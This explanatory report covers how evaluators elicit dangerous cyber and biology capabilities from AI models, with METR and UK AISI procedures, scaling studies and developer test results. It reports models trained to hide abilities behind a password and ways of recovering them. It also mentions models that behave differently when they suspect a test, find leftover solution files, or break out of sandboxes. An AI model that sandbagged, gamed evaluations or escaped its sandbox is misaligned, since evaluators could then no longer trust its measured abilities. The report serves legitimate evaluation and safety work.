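# Should AI developers share how they elicit dangerous capabilities?

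## What is elicitation, and which parts of it can be kept secret?

Elicitation means getting a trained AI model to perform as well as it can on a test. Evaluators do this by writing better prompts, giving the model tools, letting it try a task many times, or training it further. The term is used most often in discussing dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do things that would enable severe harm, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems or helping a novice make a biological weapon. AI developers run these evaluations before releasing a model and use the results to decide which safeguards it needs.

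How well a model scores depends on how it is tested. A model may fail a hacking exercise when given only the question, but pass it when given a command line and ten attempts. Developers publish only part of their testing methods, so an outsider who reads a low score often cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or was tested poorly.

### Why the tests look for the best performance

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at High needs safeguards before release, while one at Critical needs them during development. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.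 OpenAI says Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step, if it has "the right tools and access". Providing those tools and access is part of elicitation, so testers who gave Astra only a chat window might have judged it less dangerous. The thresholds may also change, since Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version of the framework was on its way.

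Tests for dangerous capabilities should measure what an adversary could get from a model rather than its typical performance. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI tries to approximate everything an adversary could extract. It uses the strongest settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds (programs around a model that let it use tools and act over many steps). If OpenAI plans to release the model's weights (the trained numbers that define it), it should also try retraining the model, because an adversary could.

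METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, makes a fuller case for thorough elicitation in its guidelines (METR, 2024). Someone may steal a model, or an employee may modify it, and anyone with the weights can improve it in ways an ordinary user cannot. Even if the weights are safe, many people will try many tricks on a popular model, and nobody can predict how much clever prompting will achieve. A developer could also cheat by tuning a model to fail the particular tasks in a test while it keeps most of the underlying ability. This is harder to do when the evaluator works hard to bring the ability out.

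How much effort evaluators should put into elicitation depends on who might misuse the model. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (July 2025), the EU's voluntary code for the most advanced models, commits signatories to at least match the elicitation abilities of the misusers relevant to each risk, and the tools and scaffolds that the model's ordinary users will have. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, similarly notes that attackers differ in technical skill, knowledge of the field and how much computing power they can pay for. So "best performance" means the best that a particular kind of attacker could plausibly get. For an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and retrain, that includes performance after quite a lot of retraining.

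Evaluators rarely measure the best performance a model can reach. The difference between the performance they measured and the performance that better methods could reach is the elicitation gap, and testing with methods too weak to show what a model can do is under-elicitation. Under-elicitation matters because success in a test shows that a model has a capability, but failure doesn't show that it lacks one. A model that fails to break into a target might have succeeded with someone else's scaffold. OpenAI accordingly treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. Developers can allow for the gap by leaving a safety margin between the measured score and the capability threshold, but they need some idea of the gap's size to choose a sensible margin. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* calls how well elicitation works "a messy empirical question".

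### The techniques

The table lists the main techniques, each with an example.

| Technique | What the evaluator does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Rewords the task or adds advice | Telling the model to break a hacking task into steps before it starts |
| Tools | Connects the model to other software | A code editor and a command line |
| Scaffold | Writes the program that runs the model over many steps | A program that summarises the work so far when the model is running out of room for text |
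| Repeated attempts | Runs the same task several times | Twelve tries at each hacking exercise, where one success is enough |
| Helpful-only model | Tests a version trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful requests | A virology question that the public version would decline to answer |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further on examples | Worked solutions to old hacking exercises |
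| Reinforcement learning on similar tasks | Lets the model practise, and rewards success | Thousands of practice exercises that a program marks automatically |

Several of these examples come from model reports (also called system cards), the documents developers publish about a model's tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) collects what developers disclosed in these reports. Anthropic reported the code editor, the command line and the automatic summaries for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and OpenAI reported the twelve attempts for GPT-5.

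Repeated attempts are the easiest elicitation technique to quantify. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds one time in ten will succeed at least once in twelve tries about 72% of the time. Whether 10% or 72% is the more relevant figure depends on whether the attacker can tell which attempt succeeded. A hacker knows at once whether a break-in has worked and can try again if it hasn't, but a novice with twelve laboratory protocols may have no way to tell which one is right.

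The last two rows of the table are forms of post-training, which is training done after a model's initial training on large amounts of text. Evaluators disagree about how much post-training a proper test needs. METR treats basic fine-tuning to make the model follow instructions and use tools competently as a minimum. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked developers' safety practices on the site AI Lab Watch, listed training on tasks similar to the test only as a "bonus" in *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* (2024). A commenter objected that machine-learning researchers routinely do this when they want to know a model's maximum ability, and that an evaluator who skips it probably does not want to find out. The commenter has the stronger argument when attackers could get the weights or the developer sells access to fine-tuning. Whether the objection holds is less clear for a model that people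 can reach only through a chat window.

### One experiment, step by step

METR's guidelines date from March 2024, and UK AISI published its protocol in July 2025. They overlap enough to follow as one procedure. Suppose an evaluator has 50 hacking exercises, each with a hidden string of text that the model must find to prove it got in. (The exercises and the scores below are invented.)

The evaluator first divides the exercises into groups, because adjusting a method while watching the final test fits it to those particular tasks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine governments and the EU, offers a rule of thumb in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026): two to five items for trying things out, 70–80% for tuning the method, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the end. Here that could mean 3, 35 and 12 exercises.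 METR calls the tuning items the development set, and the untouched ones are the test set.

The evaluator next measures a baseline to compare later improvements against. UK AISI also wants a small pilot study and a check that no test material has leaked into the tuning. METR's starting point already gives the model a fairly generous set of abilities. It should at least be able to reason in writing before it acts, use a command line and see the output, and handle tasks too long to fit in its context, the amount of text it can handle at once. If the evaluator has several versions of the model or scaffold, they continue with the strongest one. Suppose that version solves 9 of the 35 development exercises.

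The evaluator then reads the transcripts, the full records of what the model wrote and did, to find out why it failed the other 26. This is slow work, and UK AISI has since released an open-source tool, Transect, to help with it. METR sorts the failures it expects to find into three kinds:

- Spurious failures have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. A bug cuts off the instructions, the model refuses on ethical grounds, or it stops to wait for a human's approval that will never come.
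- Real failures have no obvious fix. The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea, or cannot make use of something it found out earlier.
- Tradeoffs have a fix that helps here and hurts elsewhere. A model that checks every step carefully may run out of its token budget (tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) before it finishes.

A rough check for a spurious failure is whether an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and fix it. Another sign is that the model repeats the same mistake in the same direction, such as always assuming the task is easier than it is.

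The evaluator then improves the scaffold, the prompts or the training, reruns the development exercises, and repeats. METR allows the evaluator to stop once every spurious failure is gone and one of two other conditions holds. Either the evaluator has dealt with all the major types of failure, or the five biggest causes are fixed and new ones keep appearing in their place.

The model sees the 12 held-out exercises only after this. Suppose it solves 5. Of the 7 failures, one is a refusal, one comes from a bug that cut off the instructions, one happened because the model stopped to wait for approval, and the other 4 are real. For each of the first three, METR lets the evaluator fix the problem and rerun the task, patch it and continue from that point, or count the run as a success. If all three count as successes, the score rises from 5 out of 12 (42%) to 8 out of 12 (67%) with no change in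 the model. METR permits this discretion in only one direction. If reruns and exclusions leave the score significantly lower, it treats that as evidence that someone is gaming the evaluation.

Scores can also be too high. If a model does much better on the development exercises than on the held-out ones, that suggests the elicitation method works only on the tasks used to develop it. If the model writes a complete solution with no trial and error, that suggests the answer was in its training data. The 2026 guidance from the International Network adds that more capable models may search for the answers online, find solution files left in the test environment, or behave differently when something in the input suggests a test.

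At the end, the evaluators explain in writing why each imperfect run failed. They also state that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically and do not expect another team to do much better. METR would like a second team to test that statement by trying to get better performance.

METR called these recommendations informed guesses and, when it published them, had not yet done a full evaluation by its own method. It hoped that a small, experienced team could do the work within a month, and acknowledged that misclassified failures could push the result either way. Its category of real failures includes those caused by the scaffold when a better one would take a lot of labour to build. Whether a failure counts as real therefore depends on what the evaluator knows how to do, and a developer with a better private scaffold would find fewer real failures in the same model.

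### Five things a developer can publish or withhold

An experiment like this leaves a developer with five kinds of information, and it can make a separate decision about each.

1. The scores: 8 of 12 held-out exercises solved.
2. The test questions: the exercises and their answers.
3. The test settings: the version of the model, the tools, the token budget, the number of attempts, and whether the safeguards were on.
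4. The technique itself: the scaffold's code, the exact prompts, and any data for extra training.
5. The general training recipe: how the developer made the model in the first place.

A capability score means little without the settings used to produce it. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that without an account of the elicitation behind it, a claim about a model's capabilities is only a claim about one testing configuration. Developers can also share settings without giving much away, because a rival who learns that the model had a command line and twelve attempts has learned almost nothing about how to build the scaffold.

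It is harder to separate the technique from the training recipe. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions and use tools is the first step in METR's procedure, and it is also how developers turn a raw model into a product. A developer may therefore be unable to describe its best elicitation fully without revealing part of how it builds its products. The overlap also affects safety. Another commenter on Stein-Perlman's post warned that if a developer tests an open-weight model without the newest kind of reasoning training, outsiders who later work out that recipe can build something much more capable than the model the developer tested.

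Secrecy serves different purposes for test questions and for elicitation techniques, though debates about transparency often treat the two together. A published test question can end up in the training data of later models, which then score well from memory, so it can stop working as a test. The question may also be dangerous in itself. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, limits that danger by printing one model's harmful answer with the usable details redacted and keeping the full transcript under controlled access. Publishing a technique such as a scaffold leaves the test as useful as before and lets other evaluators run it with a stronger method. The worry is that techniques make models more capable for anyone who uses them, including competitors and attackers. Some material, such as fine-tuning data full of worked answers about pathogens, is both part of a technique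 and hazardous to read.

OpenAI reserves the right to redact what it publishes about its results and safeguards, and gives "intellectual property or safety" as examples of what a redaction might protect. It does not distinguish between the two here, so a reader who finds a gap in a model report may not know which one explains it.

### Stein-Perlman's three claims

Stein-Perlman took up the secrecy of techniques in September 2024, in a two-sentence note in the appendix to *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*. "Labs" are AI developers. The note makes three claims:

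- "Labs may keep elicitation techniques secret to preserve their advantage."
- Sharing such information "seems fine in terms of safety".
- The question is "moot" for now, because labs' elicitation in dangerous-capability evaluations "seems quite basic, not using secret powerful techniques".

Elsewhere in the post he calls sharing techniques supererogatory, meaning good to do but more than anyone can demand. He does ask for either enough detail for observers to judge how powerful a scaffold is or a demonstration that it works well.

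The claim that the methods were basic rests on his survey of what developers had published, and it describes the period just after OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. He gives no evidence or argument for the safety claim. He weighs the benefits of publishing test questions against the dangers of hazardous content and contaminated training data, but he says only that publishing techniques seems fine.

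## How much does the method change the result?

Whether developers share their methods would matter little if the methods hardly affected a model's score. METR made an early attempt to measure the effect in 2024, using OpenAI's GPT-4. It wanted to estimate roughly how much more capable a model could become after an evaluation if its developer, or someone who stole it, kept improving it.

### METR's GPT-4 experiment

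METR put together 195 tasks that an assistant with a computer might do, such as building a simple web server, repairing a faulty one or researching a question online. It then ran six GPT-4 agents on them, each consisting of a model and its scaffold. Three of the agents used the same simple scaffold with successive versions of the model: the one that came out of initial training, the one OpenAI first released, and the June 2023 update.

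The other three agents kept the June model and changed the scaffold. METR first switched to OpenAI's own format for messages and tool calls, then added tools for browsing, editing files and looking at images. In the most elaborate version, the model generated eight possible actions at every step, and a second model, which METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best one.

| Agent | Success rate |
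|---|---|
| Raw model, simple scaffold | 5 ± 2% |
| June 2023 model, simple scaffold | 30 ± 6% |
| June 2023 model, METR's most elaborate scaffold | 38 ± 6% |

OpenAI's post-training raised the success rate about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 did. METR's own improvements added another 8 points, which was not statistically significant despite the real effort METR had put in. The large effect of post-training supports METR's rule that a model needs basic fine-tuning before a test. METR concluded more tentatively that dramatic further improvement is not easy to get after competent fine-tuning, though it still expected substantial room for improvement.

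METR called the results inconclusive because the measured effect could be too large or too small. It had included some groups of tasks only after seeing a similar agent succeed at a few of them, which tends to exaggerate differences between agents of about that ability. It had also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so 5% may be too low a starting point. The effect could also be too small because METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's restricted service and did not try some obvious techniques, such as training the agent on human demonstrations. Only two of the 195 tasks were hacking exercises. OpenAI had probably trained GPT-4 less for dangerous tasks than for everyday ones, so easy improvements may have remained on the dangerous tasks.

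About three quarters of the total improvement came from OpenAI's post-training, which is part of its general training recipe. An outside evaluator who receives the finished model benefits from that work without knowing how OpenAI did it. Secrecy about the recipe matters more for open-weight or stolen models, which others can retrain.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Eight points on METR's tasks and eight points on a mathematics test may be very different amounts of improvement. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) uses training compute as a common unit, meaning the amount of calculation used in a model's initial training. A technique's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the technique. For example, the gain is 5 if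 a model without the technique would need five times as much training compute to reach the same score.

One of their examples is LATS, a scaffold that makes a model explore many possible solutions and reflect on its failures. GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with ordinary prompting on a set of programming problems. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 took about ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5, so the gain from LATS is equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training compute. The comparison doesn't show how much more training compute GPT-4 would have needed to match GPT-3.5 with LATS. LATS also used about 80 times as much compute to produce each answer.

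UK AISI writes that elicitation can bring improvements comparable to increasing training compute "between five and twenty times". These figures probably come from Davidson and colleagues, who give the same numbers. But twenty is not an upper limit. Their study reports that most of the techniques it surveyed were equivalent to increasing training compute more than 5 times, and some more than 20 times. The highest minimum estimate in its main table is 3,900 times, for teaching a model to follow instructions, and it applies only to tests of instruction-following.

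The range is a poor estimate of the elicitation gap in today's models. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single figure, though they thought the figures were informative taken together. Most of the techniques help with only some kinds of task, whereas extra training compute helps with nearly everything. Developers have since built several of the techniques into their models, including step-by-step reasoning and tool use, so an evaluator can't gain from them again. SaferAI, which works on AI risk assessment, tried to extend the analysis to see how the gains change over time. It concluded that the data were insufficient and that experiments were needed to find out how well the techniques combine.

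In the study, the fine-tuning behind these techniques typically took less than 1% of the compute used for the original training, and some techniques needed no fine-tuning. Many people who could never train a leading model could therefore afford to improve one.

### Models trained to hide an ability

Evaluators normally don't know a model's true ability, so they can't tell how much of it their methods have missed. *The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Felix Hofstätter and four colleagues, avoids this problem by using language models whose ability is already known. The researchers trained the models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. A model's score with the password is the score a perfect elicitation method would reach without it.

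Some of the models had only this ordinary password training. For others the researchers used circuit-breaking, a kind of training that disrupts a model's internal processing on chosen tasks, to make the hidden ability harder to recover. They then tried to recover it without the password in several ways:

- Prompting, which included showing the model some solved examples and writing the beginning of its answer for it.
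- Activation steering, which means altering the signals inside the model while it runs.
- Fine-tuning, which changes the model's parameters.

On multiple-choice questions about weapons of mass destruction, prompting recovered the ability of both kinds of model, but steering did not. On programming problems, only fine-tuning, which includes training a model to stop refusing, recovered the ability of the circuit-broken models.

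The difference between the two tests probably comes from the length of the answer. A multiple-choice question needs one correct letter, so a partial recovery may be enough, but a program has to be right throughout. Fine-tuning can also repair the damage that circuit-breaking does to the model's parameters, while a prompt leaves the parameters unchanged.

Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning whenever evaluators can do it. An evaluator who can only prompt a model might find nothing on a test like the programming one and have no sign that anything was missing. The experiment shows that weak elicitation can miss an ability completely, but because the researchers hid these abilities on purpose, it doesn't show how often this happens with ordinary models.

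### What twenty attempts do to a 5% success rate

If a model breaks into a particular system in 5% of its attempts, its chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. An evaluator who runs the test once will very probably record a failure, even though an attacker who can try 20 times will probably get in.

The 5% here is the chance of success on one system. Evaluators more often report an average over many tasks, and sets of tasks with the same 5% average can have very different results after 20 attempts. The table shows four invented sets of 100 tasks, each with an average success rate of 5% on the first attempt.

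| How the 5% average arises | Tasks solved at least once in 20 attempts |
|---|---|
| Every task has a 5% chance | 64% |
| Half the tasks have a 9% chance, half have 1% | 52% |
| Ten tasks have a 50% chance, the rest have none | 10% |
| Five tasks always succeed, the rest never do | 5% |

Real tests usually mix easy and hard tasks. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) examined data on mathematics problems and on attempts to get models to answer harmful requests. The formula held for each problem or request, but the average rose more slowly because attempts on a few very hard ones kept failing long after the rest had succeeded. To predict the effect of many attempts, an evaluator therefore needs the success rate on each task as well as the average. Low success rates also take many attempts to measure. If each attempt at a task has a 1% chance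 of success, 20 attempts will all fail about 82% of the time.

Attempts at a single task may not be independent either. A model that misunderstands how a piece of software works may misunderstand it in every attempt, in which case 20 attempts are little better than one. A target may become harder to attack if its defenders notice the early failures. The chance of success can also rise, since an attacker who learns why an attempt failed can write better instructions for the next one.

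Misusers benefit most from repeated attempts when failures are quick and go unnoticed. Someone looking for flaws in a downloaded copy of a program can let a model fail thousands of times without anyone knowing. Attacking a company's live network is riskier because each failure may set off an alarm, and an AI developer may ban an account that keeps trying. In biology, a single attempt may take weeks in a laboratory.

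It also matters whether the model can find out that it has failed, as hackers usually can. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models resubmit answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Resubmitting raised the share of questions with at least one correct answer by 25 percentage points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when they did not.

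Repeated attempts also reveal rare successes. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. If UK AISI had run the test only once, it would probably have concluded that no model could complete the attack.

### Larger token budgets

Evaluators limit how many tokens a model may use on a task, because long runs cost money. In cybersecurity, this limit now has a large and growing effect on scores. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 joint study with the AI security company Irregular, reports that recent models can make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models needed the increase from 10 million to 50 million tokens to solve about 8% of UK AISI's tasks. Older models gained less from larger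 budgets.

In UK AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points to the success rate. UK AISI gives the example of a model that might go from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, a little over five points per doubling. That increase could take a model across a capability threshold, yet a run with the 50-million limit cost only about $10 on average. Irregular proposes judging how practical an attack is by its cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At $10 per run and a 5% success rate, one success costs $200 on average.

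UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the effect using time horizons. A model's time horizon here is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimated horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour estimate calls for some caution because it exceeds the longest task in the set, which UK AISI has put at 12 hours. AI also seems to be improving faster when models are tested at the larger budget. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at that budget.

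A low token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, so it hides the most difficult abilities. A model uses thousands of tokens on a task that would take a person a minute, and millions on one that would take an hour. One task, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

Even 50 million tokens may now be too few. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network whose designers left no deliberate way in. Both models broke in on every completed run. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens, took 15.4 hours and cost $168. A limit of 50 million would have stopped at least half of its runs before they finished. The network had no human defenders, though, and a misconfigured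 router gave the models a better starting position than UK AISI intended. UK AISI also said better scaffolds, larger budgets or a person guiding the model could improve the results.

Larger budgets help less in some other subjects. McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at UK AISI, tested six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. They compared scores at the largest budget evaluators typically use with scores at a larger one.

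| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Academic questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Computer tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

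The gains varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The gains in software were small because evaluators already use large budgets there. UK AISI found that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. A developer that tested with 1 million tokens would miss this improvement, while one that used the typical budget would already have most of it. On HealthBench, extra tokens did almost nothing, even from a very low starting point. More tokens seem to help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit.

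McFadyen and colleagues also divided a fixed number of tokens among ten separate attempts instead of spending them all on one long attempt. This helped newer models less than older ones on all five benchmarks. On some of them, the newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. Repeated attempts can still help an attacker with enough money to give each one the full token budget, because extra attempts can then only raise the chance of success.

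### Better scaffolds

Measurements of how much scaffolds change scores vary, and they show no clear trend as models improve. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examines the public leaderboard for SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix faults in real software. For models that appear with more than one scaffold, the median difference between the best and worst score is 15.6 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores with nine scaffolds differ by up to 29.8 points. Some of this variation has other causes, since repeat entries with the same scaffold and model differed by a median of 5.4 points.

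*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds under more controlled conditions, using five models and a set of general assistant tasks. The largest difference was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder tasks, after Starace excluded runs affected by a software fault. This contradicted Starace's prediction that the most capable models would depend least on the scaffold, although the difference for GPT-5.5 on the same tasks was only 6 points. The scaffold's design may not explain all 28 points, because the simplest scaffold had different tools from the other two. Starace also ran all the models with their reasoning mode off, which a serious evaluator would not do today.

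METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found almost no difference between METR's general-purpose scaffolds and the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised for their own models. METR resampled the results many times to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's simple scaffold in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's scaffold in only 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result. The products may have been at a disadvantage because their makers designed them for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, although there was no user to respond.

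These studies disagree partly because they compare different things. The leaderboard figures measure the gap between the best and worst scaffolds, and a bad scaffold can hold a model back. In METR's GPT-4 experiment, two open-source agents, including the popular AutoGPT, did noticeably worse than METR's simple scaffold with the same model. In 2026 METR compared scaffolds that were all reasonably good. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* also reports fairly small differences, with success rates for the same model varying by 0 to 8 points, although some scaffolds used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as others. METR's 2026 comparison is more relevant to secrecy, because outside evaluators already have competent public scaffolds and need to know how much a private one would add.

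*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without improving its overall score. A model might solve 30 out of 100 hacking exercises with each of two scaffolds, but solve the exercise that worries evaluators most with only one of them. An evaluator looking for the most dangerous thing a model can do would have to try both.

METR's 2026 comparison reports overall time horizons without separating out hacking, so it can't show whether the scaffold matters more for hacking tasks. None of these comparisons tests the scaffolds that developers use in their own dangerous-capability evaluations, so a developer could have a much better scaffold that these results don't reflect.

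## How do developers elicit dangerous capabilities now?

Developers' model reports are the main public record of how they test their own models. Some methods have changed a good deal since September 2024, when Stein-Perlman described elicitation in dangerous-capability evaluations as basic. In one test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model spent more than a day attacking a web browser, with up to 64 subagents (further instances of a model that take on parts of the work). But OpenAI's main biology tests still consist of questions about laboratory work.

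### The picture in 2024

Stein-Perlman compared what developers had published with a list of good practices. He ranked Google DeepMind first, OpenAI level with Anthropic or slightly ahead, Meta far behind them, and everyone else lower still, though he endorsed this ranking only weakly. It also covered practices other than elicitation, such as how much developers disclosed and how much access they gave outside evaluators. He asked all top three developers to improve their elicitation.

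Meta's elicitation was the weakest of the four. Meta used none of the usual techniques in CyberSecEval 2, its set of cybersecurity tests. When Google's Project Naptime applied some basic ones, the score on one group of those tests rose from 5% to 100%. Meta acknowledged this in CyberSecEval 3 but still did no elicitation. The omission was especially serious for Meta because it released its models' weights, so anyone could have applied the same techniques to them.

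In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that it had run some of its evaluations without certain "basic elicitation techniques", such as best-of-N (generating several answers and keeping the best) and chain-of-thought prompting (asking the model to reason in writing before it answers). Anthropic added that it believed the elicitation gap was small, but Stein-Perlman thought this was hard to reconcile with its earlier statements.

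The admission supports Stein-Perlman's claim that the methods were basic, but it also shows how hard they were to judge from outside. He had credited Anthropic with using chain-of-thought prompting, based on what its documents implied and on conversations with its staff, and he had to publish a correction. Since he was wrong about one of the simplest techniques, he could also have missed a sophisticated one.

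### Getting past refusals

A model that refuses to answer a question gets the same score as one that doesn't know the answer, unless the testers correct for refusals. OpenAI did this in two ways when it tested GPT-6 Astra's knowledge of biology. For the Critical threshold, which concerns help for experts creating new threats, it tested a helpful-only model as well as the ordinary one. For the High threshold, which concerns help for novices with known threats, it tested the ordinary model and counted every refusal as correct.

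| Test for the High threshold | OpenAI's warning level | Score with refusals counted as wrong | Score with refusals counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The correction changed the outcome of the tacit knowledge test, which has 60 multiple-choice questions on things people usually learn only by doing the work. Judging from the two scores, Astra got 38 questions right and 6 wrong, and refused or only partly answered the other 16. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores. By that method, Astra would have scored 38 out of 44, or 86%.

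Counting refusals as correct is cautious, since it can only raise the score. But it means 16 of the 60 results are assumptions, when a helpful-only model could have supplied actual answers. It also makes models harder to compare. OpenAI attributes the largest jumps in its biology scores mostly to Astra refusing more often than earlier models, so the jumps are poor evidence of new ability.

A helpful-only model doesn't always score higher than the ordinary version. In a test of predicting which animal cells a coronavirus can enter, the helpful-only version scored 0.45 and the ordinary version 0.42. In a test of predicting how small changes affect a human protein, the helpful-only version scored lower, at 0.35 against 0.40. The differences may be noise, or the training that removes refusals may slightly damage other abilities. Both versions scored well below OpenAI's warning levels, which were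 0.75 for the coronavirus test and 0.60 for the protein test. A developer that tests both versions and uses the higher score, as OpenAI did for the protein test, doesn't need to know in advance which is stronger.

Anthropic can more easily separate a model's ability from the effect of its safeguards, because it releases its strongest model in two forms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that they are the same model, but Fable has additional safeguards against high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic also turned off safeguards for some comparisons. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of 1,829 previously published software flaws, while Claude Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its safeguards disabled. If Anthropic had left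 them on, blocked requests might have caused part of the difference.

Anthropic has used helpful-only models too. In his blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's account of checking a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability evaluations. The transcripts came from a helpful-only version, the final model and two partly trained versions. Testing partly trained versions is useful if later training, such as training to refuse, hides an ability the model already had.

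### Scaffolds, attempts and time

OpenAI's cybersecurity tests of Astra ranged from standard benchmarks to attacks on real software.

| Test | Task | Conditions | Astra's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome into working attacks | Five attempts per flaw | 100% |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how 262 compiled programs function without their source code | Four attempts per program | 99.2% |
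| Sandbox Bench | Break into 22 pieces of software, inspired by those in OpenAI's own systems | Source code provided | 10 of 22 |
| Browser test | Find unknown flaws in a widely used browser and exploit them | Web access, up to 64 subagents | Succeeded |
| Operating-system test | Find unknown flaws in a widely used operating system and exploit them | Web access, up to 64 subagents | Succeeded within 12 hours |

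Two of the benchmarks are now too easy to reveal an elicitation gap. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried, so a better scaffold could not have raised its score. Memory may also have helped. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then remembered a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI therefore made a version of the test with flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered two previously unreported flaws.

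The browser and operating-system tests are better evidence of what an attacker might achieve. Astra used Codex, OpenAI's coding product, with a reasoning setting called Ultra. It first broke into the browser after 29 hours, but experts found that the copy it attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. OpenAI asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. Both tests go far beyond the methods that Anthropic admitted leaving out in 2024.

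Current elicitation methods still have limits. OpenAI's experts supervised the model for safety and checked its results, but they could not give it ideas or steer it away from dead ends. This restriction suits the Critical threshold, which concerns what a model can do without human intervention. But a skilled attacker would be free to guide the model, and OpenAI notes that people who do this research with AI agents normally guide them. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post had suggested testing a person and a model together, since the pair can be much stronger than either alone.

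Anthropic did something similar in biology, and Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Experts worked on one of two scenarios with Mythos 5.2, and 27 of the 32 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that the work done with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. But no team's report has scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

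The teams in Anthropic's trials also reported significant problems with the product and its tools. Some would probably count as spurious failures under METR's guidelines, because fixing the software would improve the results without changing the model. A misuser with better software might therefore get more out of Mythos 5.2 than these experts did.

Outside evaluators can reach a lower estimate than the developer. The security company Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular saw no successful attacks on targets with all their defences in place, but OpenAI did in its own tests. Better elicitation by OpenAI is only one possible explanation, because the targets were different and Irregular tested Astra without access to the public internet. But someone who had seen only Irregular's results might have concluded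 that Astra was below the Critical threshold.

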